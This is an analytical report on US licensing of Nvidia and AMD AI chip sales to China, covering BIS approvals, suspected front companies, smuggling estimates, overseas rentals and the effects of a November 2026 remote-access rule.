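About two-fifths of the approved chips were for buyers outside the six best-known companies, unless ByteDance or DiDi had further orders under other names. BIS cleared about two dozen companies to buy or handle the H200, including Tesla's Shanghai business, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, citing The New York Times. The lesser-known buyers were approved for more chips than Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD combined, and they are harder to investigate.

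### One in four, or one in three

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants to deny China all AI chips, called it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list received over 30% of the chips. He doubted that Commerce had done any serious national security review, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). His figure is correct as a share of approvals, since Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD had permission for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total.

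But the Pentagon listed three of the four in June, after the approvals. Tencent was the only one on the list when BIS made its decisions, and its share was 17%. BIS had some warning about the others, since the Pentagon had posted all three names for an hour in February. Pentagon officials may have had a chance to object to Tencent's order, because the Pentagon normally helps review licence applications and BIS told CNBC that its decisions involve several agencies. It isn't known whether they objected.

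The list is also a poor measure of military risk. The Pentagon did not mention the army in its published reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu. McGuire's 31% is better evidence that two government departments disagreed about these companies than that about a third of the chips would go to the military.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, saw the same records as a sign of restraint. He told CNBC that BIS had approved "about one out of every four" chips. BIS did hold back many chips, but the approval rate does not show whether it held them back from the riskier buyers, which is what matters for the licensing policy.

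The known cases suggest that licences have not separated safe buyers from risky ones. Tencent was the only one of the four companies already on the Pentagon's list, and the only one accused of a link to the army itself, yet it got every chip it asked for, as did Baidu and BYD. Alibaba, which was not yet on the list, got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested. The other 875,000 were about a third of all the chips that BIS did not approve, so this one order explains much of the low approval rate.

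A ceiling of 75,000 chips explains these outcomes better than a judgement about each buyer. The ceiling is a reasonable way to limit China's computing power, and it fits the White House's argument that the danger lies in the number of chips. But it treats Tencent and DiDi alike. BIS says it gave Congress its rejections as well as its approvals. The names of the refused buyers, with the reasons, would be much better evidence than the overall rate of whether BIS separates safe buyers from risky ones.

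Rasgon also thought the number approved was "not that many", which is true for Nvidia's business, but the number is large relative to China's supply. The approved chips have the total processing performance of about 286,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 output will equal at most 160,000 B300s.

### The same risk rating for every buyer

The committee also found that every application from Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as "low". RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) makes clear that this was the sellers' opinion, not a conclusion by BIS. Both sellers had an obvious interest in giving a low rating, and because the rating never varied, it could not help officials decide which of two dozen companies needed a closer look.

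One application shows how little the rating meant. On 6 April Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Hong Kong company. An investigation by The New York Times and the research firm Strider Technologies, as summarised by the conservative site RedState, traced Lettall's owners. The parent group also owns 80% of a company that makes components for Chinese radar and missile systems, and another company in the group runs a Shanghai supercomputing centre leased from AVIC, the state-owned maker of fighter jets. The investigation also linked the group to relatives of the former Megaspeed executive whose relationship with Jensen Huang led to his resignation.

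Nvidia says it has never shipped an H200 to Lettall and will not do so. But it told the government that a sale to this group carried a low risk of diversion after it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. Either Nvidia did not trace the ownership or it did not think the ownership mattered. The reporters traced it from outside the company, so Nvidia could presumably have done the same.

BIS says it examines the national security risk of every application itself, and it may have rated some of these sales riskier than the sellers did. If so, any comparison with what later happened to the chips should use BIS's ratings rather than the sellers'.

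### Maginfra and New Matrix

Companies other than the buyer also handle the chips, and Nvidia's applications named those that would build the H200s into servers. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, singled out two of them, Maginfra and New Matrix, as suspected smuggling fronts and called both "fake companies".

His suspicion is based largely on visits by reporters. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that New Matrix's listed address in Beijing was empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it. New Matrix was then 17 months old, and its website named no staff. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the US put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts who studied the records thought New Matrix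 might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

Even if New Matrix moved to this address only in the autumn, months after its approval, its earlier address should have worried a reviewer just as much. It was a compound where thousands of companies are registered on paper. In its own May 2025 guidance, BIS told sellers to look out for customers with little online presence, implausible installation sites and empty offices.

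Maginfra's office also looked deserted when a reporter visited in September. Analysts believe the company is an offshoot of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that the US put on the Entity List in 2023. The two share staff and patents. But Maginfra seems to be a real business. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* cites Chinese contracts and procurement records in which Maginfra supplied powerful computers to universities and state-owned firms. If it lets Inspur buy what Inspur cannot buy under its own name, it would be a more serious problem than an empty shell, because a working business could handle thousands of chips without attracting attention.

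The suspended affiliates rule might not have covered either company, because it is based only on ownership, and the evidence against Maginfra mostly concerns people and patents. BIS would have had to investigate, as the reporters did.

It is also unclear how much harm an assembler could do under a licence that names someone else as the final buyer. The assembler holds the chips for a time and could keep or replace some of them, but the buyer would notice if servers arrived without their processors. The risk is greater if the buyer colludes with the assembler, or if the assembler also sells servers to other customers and can mix the stock.

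Some approved buyers raise similar questions. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology runs partly from a data centre owned by Range, a cloud company whose founder is related to several Yindun executives. Range provides computing for a satellite programme run by Hebei province's defence bureau. Shanghai Jiatang grew out of Datang Telecom, a state-owned chip maker that supplies the army. The New York Times describes Jiatang as a licensed buyer, while RedState includes it among the installers.

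Neither connection proves that an H200 would be used for military work, since families in many countries own several businesses and companies change hands. But case-by-case review exists for connections like these, and they are more troubling for BIS than the sales to Tencent. Tencent is well known, so people can argue about whether to sell to it, but in New Matrix's case it isn't clear that BIS knew whom it was approving.

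### The buyers' edits to the conditions

Licence conditions are supposed to make up for what reviewers cannot find out in advance, but Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to those conditions through Nvidia. More details emerged when four members of Congress privately questioned Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, on 2 December.

According to the committee's summary, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, personally gave Teter the proposed conditions and asked him to join the call with American agencies and summarise what the Chinese companies wanted. Tencent and Baidu may have commented too.

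Nobody has shown that the edits changed anything. The committee has published a summary, but not the draft conditions or the edits. Alibaba might have pointed out that a reporting deadline was impossible to meet, which would have made the conditions work better. It might also have asked to disclose less about the customers who use its chips remotely, which would have weakened the most important part of the conditions. Comparing the draft with the final licences would settle this, and Mast's committee, which asked Kessler in November to testify, could demand both.

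Even if BIS rejected every edit, the buyers got an early look at how it planned to check on them. The advantage was small, because BIS published the main requirements in January.

### How many chips China received

As of 11 May, the records listed the shipments as approved but not shipped. According to FDD, Kessler confirmed to Congress on 14 July that Chinese companies had bought some H200s but said there had been "very few shipments". Nvidia now says it made "limited shipments" and has stopped them. Yet in November it reported $2.4 billion of such sales in a single quarter.

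Nvidia's accounts help reconcile these statements. In its filing for the three months to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) said it had made "a fraction of the allowed shipments", worth less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue. H200 sales to China were thus less than $890 million, and most of the money therefore came in after Kessler testified. His testimony could have been accurate in July and still have given Congress a poor idea of the sales that were about to follow.

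In the next three months, to 25 October, sales reached $2.4 billion, compared with data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion (Mathur, 2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed products in Nvidia's Hopper family, including the H200, so H200 sales alone may have been lower.

Nvidia has not published the number of chips. If each sold for $25,000 to $35,000, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 69,000 to 96,000 of them. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms* cites a Washington Post figure of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips approved by BIS by May. Nvidia would therefore have delivered between an eighth and a sixth of that number during the quarter. This is in line with a Reuters report, cited by Financial Express, that several large Chinese internet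 companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

That is a small part of Nvidia's sales, and Rasgon called the trade a "rounding error", but it was substantial for the buyers. By total processing performance, 69,000 H200s equal about 20,000 B300s, or at least an eighth of what the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make in the year.

Reuters reported that 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China since the programme began total less than $3.3 billion. Nvidia might not yet have booked the sales, or other companies might own some of the chips. Until someone explains the gap, Nvidia's revenue is the better guide to what it has sold.

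AMD had approval for about 300,000 chips. It responded publicly to the records by saying that it complies with American export law, but it did not say how many chips it had shipped.

Beijing had more influence on these numbers than BIS did. Nvidia said in its July filing that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and that it could not sell everything it had licences for. It took a $400 million charge in the first half of its financial year for H200s and orders it no longer needed. It also said it had been unable to pass any of the 25% tariff on to its customers, so the tariff did not deter them. The licence reviewers therefore can't take credit for the small number of deliveries. If Beijing had allowed the imports, up to 879,868 chips could have gone to China based on the reviews described above.

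Nvidia's accounts don't show who uses its chips. The company reports revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, and it warns that the end customer and shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided about $11 billion, or 9.5% of its revenue, in the October quarter, according to Inquisitr. Licensed Hopper chips made up less than a quarter of that.

### Checking what happens after delivery

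BIS focused mostly on the period before a chip leaves the United States. Nextgov reported that the required third-party tests cover a chip's performance and security. These tests prevent Nvidia from shipping a more powerful chip than it declared, but they don't establish who will use the chip a year later.

To follow the chips, a reviewer would need their serial numbers at every handover, from the American inspection to the assembler and then to the data centre. If 10,000 chips went to New Matrix and 9,400 arrived at the buyer's site, the reviewer would notice within weeks that 600 were missing. The tracking that the Chip Security Act would require could supply some of this information automatically, and it would be more reliable than the assembler's paperwork.

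BIS also has to visit the data centres, and it has been short of people to do it. In August 2025 posts in its China-based export control offices were vacant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. Witnesses at a House hearing that November blamed weak enforcement partly on staff shortages, Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports. BIS says it has since hired more than 90 enforcement staff. Staff in Washington can investigate companies like New Matrix remotely, as The New York Times' analysts did, but they still need Beijing's permission to enter a building in China.

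Records of use are the hardest to obtain. A cloud company's scheduling software logs which customer ran a job, on how many chips and for how long. With those logs, a reviewer could ask why a small software firm had rented 5,000 H200s for a month. Because Tencent would produce the logs, the reviewer would need a way to test them, for example by comparing the hours they account for with the electricity the servers used. If the chips drew full power all month and the logs accounted for only half of it, Tencent would need to explain the rest. Chinese secrecy law might prevent Tencent from handing over the logs or the electricity data. A reseller working for an army unit could also appear in the logs under its own innocuous name.

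BIS would have the most influence if it released the chips in stages. Tencent had permission for 75,000 H200s and seems unlikely to have received more than a small part of them. BIS could require satisfactory records for each delivery before allowing the next, so a buyer who refused to open its logs would lose only the chips it had not yet received. Nvidia could demand the same as a condition of sale. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Nvidia's board set up a panel in November to oversee compliance with export controls. That panel would presumably review any decision to resume shipments.

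## Whether chips and computing power reach barred users

Commerce's licensing records cover only the buyers that applied. A Chinese army laboratory has little reason to apply because BIS would refuse it, so researchers and reporters have looked for evidence that such users get American chips in Chinese procurement notices, customs data, company registers and criminal cases. A procurement notice can name the organisation that wants a chip but rarely shows how the chip got into China. Customs data and indictments trace chips across borders, but often only as far as a trader or front company, so the final user stays unknown.

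### What the army and the universities ask for

For many purchases, Chinese public bodies publish a tender that describes what they want, then an award notice that names the winning supplier and the price. Neither document proves that Nvidia chips were delivered, because the supplier may fail to find them, or may supply another make if the tender asks only for something that matches Nvidia's specifications.

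WireScreen, a business-intelligence firm, reviewed about 3,800 Chinese procurement records for high-end chips and computing. It found about 500 cases between 2019 and 2025 in which military units sought Nvidia products, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. The units came from nearly every branch of the armed forces and included groups working on war games and simulations of nuclear explosions. One cybersecurity unit wanted servers with Nvidia's A100 chip to run a password-cracking program.

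John Costello, who wrote the study, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The data show that the army wanted these chips, contrary to Jensen Huang's claim that it would avoid American technology, but they are much weaker evidence of what it received. They also begin years before the October 2022 controls, at a time when Nvidia could sell A100s to most Chinese buyers without a licence.

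Some of the suppliers are official Nvidia partners. In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's partner directory, which lists more than 120 Chinese firms, with WireScreen's database of government purchases. At least 23 partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List or others tied to the military. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000). One partner, the Suzhou subsidiary of the server maker Amax, won more than 7 million yuan of contracts from four universities on the Entity List.

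These awards are weak evidence of diversion, because the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. Shandong Yiran, a partner that has supplied military buyers, told The Wire China that none of its deals with them included Nvidia products. Some Nvidia products can also legally go to a listed university if they are made outside the United States, fall below the technical limits and contain few controlled parts. Nvidia replied that joining its network "does not mean they receive products from us". It didn't answer questions about how it checks its partners, and the awards are stronger evidence of a problem with those checks than of diversion.

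C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). Buyers often included these chips in large orders for many products, which makes the chips harder for American regulators to notice, according to the group's report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*.

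Only two of the four examples in its fact sheet specify a restricted processor. A research institute under the industry ministry awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two Nvidia A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. If the total of 56 includes those twelve, fewer than 56 were bought.

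The age of a chip also affects whether its presence in China is evidence of illegal export. Nvidia sold the A100 there until October 2022, then the A800, designed for the Chinese market, until export controls were extended to cover it a year later. A reseller could fill an order for either from stock that entered China legally. The H200 has been under export controls since 2023, and the first licensed deliveries came only in 2026, so an H200 in a Chinese laboratory before then almost certainly arrived illegally.

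A Bloomberg review, published by The Straits Times in June 2026 as *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, found that at least seven universities that support the armed forces or the defence industry were seeking access to Nvidia H200 chips, the earliest in June 2025. More than 25 military-linked universities and laboratories were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, and six of the universities were on the Entity List.

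Bloomberg counted an institution as military-linked if, for example, it did joint research with the army or defence companies, but not if it only hosted army visits or recruiters. Bloomberg found no evidence that anyone had broken US export rules, and no sign that the institutions wanted large numbers of chips. It also couldn't tell whether any of the seven got H200s.

### The H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical University

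In November 2026 Reuters found that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, had bought two Nvidia H200 chips. The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. A record dated 21 October on its website shows that it bought the chips for 874,700 yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The seller was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known local company, and the chips were for the university's management school.

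The price works out at roughly $65,000 a chip, nearly twice the normal price of an H200. The difference might be a smuggler's premium, a reseller's margin or the cost of other parts in the order. By October Nvidia had delivered tens of thousands of H200s to licensed buyers. One of those buyers might have resold the two chips in breach of its licence, or they might equally have been smuggled. Only a resale by a licensed buyer would be evidence against the licensing system, and the record doesn't show which happened.

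In January the university's cybersecurity school had also awarded two seven-month contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan, to rent access to a server with eight H200s. The school wanted to adapt AI models and train them by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Each contract cost about half as much as the two chips the management school later bought.

None of the H200s in these rentals could have come from the licensed sales, because the Commerce Department's records still listed every approved chip as unshipped in May. If the servers were in China, someone had brought the chips in illegally. If they were abroad, renting them was probably lawful at the time, even for a listed university. Reuters found little information in the records about where the chips came from.

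Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities and research institutions that bought restricted Nvidia chips or rented time on them from Chinese suppliers. Several had close links to the defence industry or military research. In the same month, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that the state centre was still obtaining the company's products.

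Nvidia argues that these quantities are trivial. One spokesperson told Bloomberg it would be "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Another told The New York Times that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. This is a good reason not to fear that a university will train a leading model from scratch.

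Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, points out that a single eight-chip server is enough to adapt one of China's leading open models for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. Alibaba and others let anyone download such models, so the army can adapt a finished model, which takes far less computing power than training one. Chinese chips could do the same work, though Deng expects them to be significantly slower.

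### Shipments across borders

Customs data can show that restricted goods were shipped, which a tender cannot. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS 2026), published in September, combines customs data with procurement contracts and company records. It identifies 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

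An unlicensed shipment to Hong Kong breaks the rules just as one to the mainland does. Customs records may not show who ends up with the goods, because the listed importer may be only a trader. An earlier C4ADS review, done with The New York Times, had a similar limit. It covered over 100,000 procurement documents, and trade data also showed a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers C4ADS identified as marked with restricted Nvidia chips.

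C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that documents name explicitly and searched only about six months of government records. That is a fair judgement about the total, but the procurement figure is based on contracts, which don't show that every item reached its buyer.

### Criminal cases and the size of the trade

The best-proven transfers to military-linked users involved technology other than AI chips, and came from large, established suppliers with compliance departments. In July 2025 the American design-software company Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed chip-design technology to listed organisations that develop supercomputers for the military. BIS's *News and Updates* records a $95 million penalty for Cadence, a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking machines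 sent to a listed company in China, and a $36 million settlement with the German company Bosch over sensors and software for Huawei.

Criminal cases over AI chips mostly involve intermediaries. Under the Trump administration, the Justice and Commerce departments have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Prosecutors in Florida alleged that two men used a fake property company to send Nvidia chips to China, and told the court that 400 A100s had arrived there, according to Fortune (2026).

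*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, adds up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025. It converts every chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which are about as fast as H200s.

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | H100 equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | Indictment of March 2026 |
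| Megaspeed | About 50,000 | About 111,000 | Press reports of a gap between imports and installed chips |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea agreement |
| Florida property company | 400 | 126 | Prosecutors' statements in court |
| All others | About 26,000 | About 26,000 | Indictments and press investigations |

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in these allegations. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the American server maker, a sales manager and a contractor directed at least $2.5 billion of servers to a South-east Asian company that lacked the capacity to use them. The indictment alleges that a little over $500 million of these servers reached China in April and May 2025. It gives no figure for how much of the rest went there, but other passages suggest that prosecutors believe most of it did.

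Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. That would be seven to ten times the number of H200s Nvidia probably delivered under licence in its October quarter. Epoch's range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because it has to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. It assumes publicly known cases make up between 10% and 80% of the total, and bases its middle value of about 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

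Epoch also estimated the trade by multiplying the number of dealers in China by how much each sells, and got a similar result. Both estimates rely partly on the same press investigations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The low end of the range is easier to defend because it requires little undetected smuggling, but it still assumes that most of the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations are true.

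### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is the main public evidence of diversion, but the missing processors might have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch's model allows that none went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

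C4ADS searched company registers and found a web of Megaspeed owners who "may have ties" to China. If Megaspeed's parent were Chinese, the headquarters test would cover the company even if no chip left South-east Asia. In the United States, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two Nvidia customers have Chinese owners. Chinese ownership is a reason to check where a customer's chips are, but it doesn't show that any have moved.

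Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and the next month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the two departments described these steps in a joint statement in November 2026 that announced no charges and didn't identify the rules Megaspeed might have broken. Investigators could be looking at the missing chips, Megaspeed's ownership or its rentals to Chinese customers.

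Accounts also differ on when Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed. The joint statement gives June 2025 as when Megaspeed went on Nvidia's "no sell" list. Tim Teter, the Nvidia lawyer, told members of Congress that the decision to block sales came in October 2025, according to a committee summary reported by The Straits Times. Teter added that he may not have told Nvidia's other customers in South-east Asia about the decision, so some of them may have kept selling Nvidia equipment to Megaspeed.

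According to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two weeks after Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang became public. The listing came more than two years after the investigation began and was the first since October 2025. CNA also cites a Reuters report that Washington had held off listing more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A company's absence from the Entity List is therefore poor evidence that officials have no concerns about it.

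Singapore has its own investigation. Earlier in November its government complained that it had received only "limited" help from American agencies, despite repeated requests.

### Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary

BIS added six other companies to the list on the same day. Five were Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, and businesses in Malaysia and Thailand that BIS linked to Megaspeed. One of these, MSFusion, had denied a week earlier that it had any ownership link to Megaspeed. The sixth was Apex Enterprise Solutions. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* confirmed from corporate records that Alibaba Group ultimately owns it. According to Bloomberg, this may have been the first time Washington used the list against part of Alibaba.

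BIS's stated reason for listing the seven companies was a "significant risk" that they were, or could become, involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not describe any specific violation by Apex, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to "seek all legal avenues". BIS can list a company based on risk alone, so the listing doesn't establish that Apex did anything wrong.

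Public records show that Apex helped finance Megaspeed. The two signed a service agreement in January 2024. That June, Apex made a prepayment of up to nearly $474 million, secured on Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. CNA's source put Apex's prepayments at about $4.2 billion, but that figure also covers other data-centre companies.

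A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the money worked as a deposit, because new cloud companies usually wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. This is plausible, and large prepayments are common in the business. The payment also gave Alibaba a reason to know what Megaspeed owned. The Malaysian subsidiary had pledged specified computing and network equipment to Apex, and a creditor would normally want a list of what was pledged. If chips did disappear, Apex's records could help show whether Alibaba knew.

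### Renting abroad

Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba, and most companies regarded such rentals as lawful until the November 2026 rule. Under BIS's disputed reading of the headquarters test, exporting some of those chips could still have been illegal, even if they never left Malaysia.

Renting chips abroad gives Chinese customers much the same benefit as smuggling them, but no chip enters China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch's estimate of 660,000 covers only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out rentals.

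Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, did not distinguish between chip smuggling and the use of chips abroad when she criticised Commerce in November. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, she cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Those reports support her complaint that Commerce left a route open, but they don't show that ByteDance received smuggled chips.

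### Which buyers the evidence reaches

The named users are mostly universities and research institutes. C4ADS found 56 chips in six and a half months of procurement records, while Epoch's list of allegations covers about 157,000 over two years. Even if the records missed 99 of every 100 purchases, universities could not account for that many.

If Epoch is roughly right, most smuggled chips went to buyers that don't publish tenders. These were most likely private companies, including some outside the technology industry. Epoch describes a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. But nobody has published a breakdown by buyer, and prosecutors have mostly charged the people who moved the chips, whom the US can reach more easily than their customers.

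Alibaba is the only one of the four large private companies that these sources connect to smuggling. Bloomberg reported in May 2026, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, that Alibaba was among the final customers for the Super Micro servers. Alibaba replied that it had no business ties with Super Micro or any broker in the indictment, and that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. The US government has not charged Alibaba. Delivery records at a trial would be the best test of the allegation.

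None of the studies and cases described here names ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu as a recipient of smuggled chips. This does not prove that they stayed within the rules, since all three had reason to want more chips than they could buy legally. But ByteDance had a legal alternative in South-east Asia that would have been less risky than buying smuggled servers for its own data centres.

A large company that obtained its chips legally can also provide computing power or AI services to a barred user. In November 2026 The New York Times reported that Alibaba had used its AI technology to help a laboratory with links to the Chinese military. Alibaba called any suggestion that it serves the military groundless and pointed out that its cloud contracts prohibit military use. That clause gives Alibaba grounds to cut off a customer but doesn't stop a laboratory from signing the contract.

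## Whether denial slows these companies

A laboratory that adapts one model needs only a handful of chips, and export controls will rarely stop it from getting them. Alibaba and ByteDance need tens of thousands, so the controls have a better chance of slowing them. Supporters of denial say the controls are doing so, while opponents say they mainly speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Both could be right, since a company might lose two years but gain a domestic supplier it would otherwise have neglected.

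### Training on rented chips

Until November 2026 the two companies made up for much of the shortage by renting. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-east Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Training can be done in a distant data centre because no user is waiting for an answer. A Singapore data-centre executive quoted by TechSpot called the arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware while staying within the rules.

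Neither company publishes its overseas capacity. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that the amount of compute Chinese customers get from cloud providers is unknown, so the best estimates come from individual deals.

For Alibaba, the most useful clue is Megaspeed, which rented it much of its computing power. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. If they were the same mix of models as the 50,000 or so that were missing, they had the power of about 190,000 H100s. Alibaba used only part of this, though it may have rented from others too. For ByteDance, the $480 million loan that Aolani Cloud sought would have paid for about 12,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each, equivalent to about 41,000 H100s. ByteDance's total could be much larger, since this was a single deal.

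The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which cites Nikkei Asia. If China lost that quarter, it would need to expand its remaining computing power by a third to make up the loss. Alibaba and ByteDance probably got a larger share of their computing power from remote access, because the national total includes state-funded data centres that must install Chinese chips.

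Smaller companies may also have depended on American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow into China. The claim rests on one person's research, and the companies could have rented the chips lawfully abroad.

### The first weeks of the November rule

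Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease B300s in Indonesia from next year and suspended talks on other deals, according to a report by The Information cited in Korea JoongAng Daily. The lease almost certainly exceeded the rule's limit, which works out to 222 B300s per data centre. Within that limit, the contract would have cost more than $670,000 per chip, many times the price of buying a B300.

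Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, Chan reports. Lau had little reason to announce a delay he didn't expect, although he could also have blamed the rule for a delay that had other causes.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, may lower the company's computing target, which The Straits Times reports is to have data centres that can draw more than 20 gigawatts of electricity by 2032. Wu expects cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the financial year that starts in April 2027, compared with 53% in the latest quarter.

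News reports differ on whether the rule caused the lower forecast. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that the target "remains" 30% to 45%, which suggests Alibaba had set it earlier. But 凤凰网 and HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會* (2026) report that Wu tied the forecast to the rule, so the rule probably explains at least part of the lower forecast.

The Japanese bank Mizuho expects the rule to slow Alibaba's cloud growth but calls this a delay, according to 凤凰网. It slightly raised its target price for Alibaba's shares, partly because scarce computing power could support cloud prices and margins. Alibaba's profits are therefore a poor measure of how much the rule slows its AI work.

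The shipments that Samsung and TSMC held back were chips for Chinese customers, so the rule is also restricting some of the products that could replace Nvidia's.

Most of this evidence is forecasts. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit can continue until 17 February 2027, so the rule has so far mostly blocked new capacity rather than removing existing capacity.

### Alibaba's own chips

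Wu expects Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, to fill much of the gap. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on its own chips, Yicai Global reports, and expects those chips to fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. After 2027, the vast majority of its new AI chips should come from T-Head. Alibaba will also buy chips from other Chinese makers for inference, which means running models for users.

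T-Head's Zhenwu M890 goes into service this year, but the stronger V900, which Wu has called the most powerful AI chip in China, reaches mass production only in 2027 and 2028. Wu said those could be China's two tightest years for computing power, according to HK01. It takes about eight of the T-Head chips that Alibaba supplied to China Unicom in 2025 to match the peak speed of one H200, so the new models would have to be much faster to match it.

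Wu also has an interest in sounding confident, because T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in November. The model now in training will be a better test of his claims.

### Huawei's output

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. That would be less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Feith gave the Senate a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, equivalent to roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100s.

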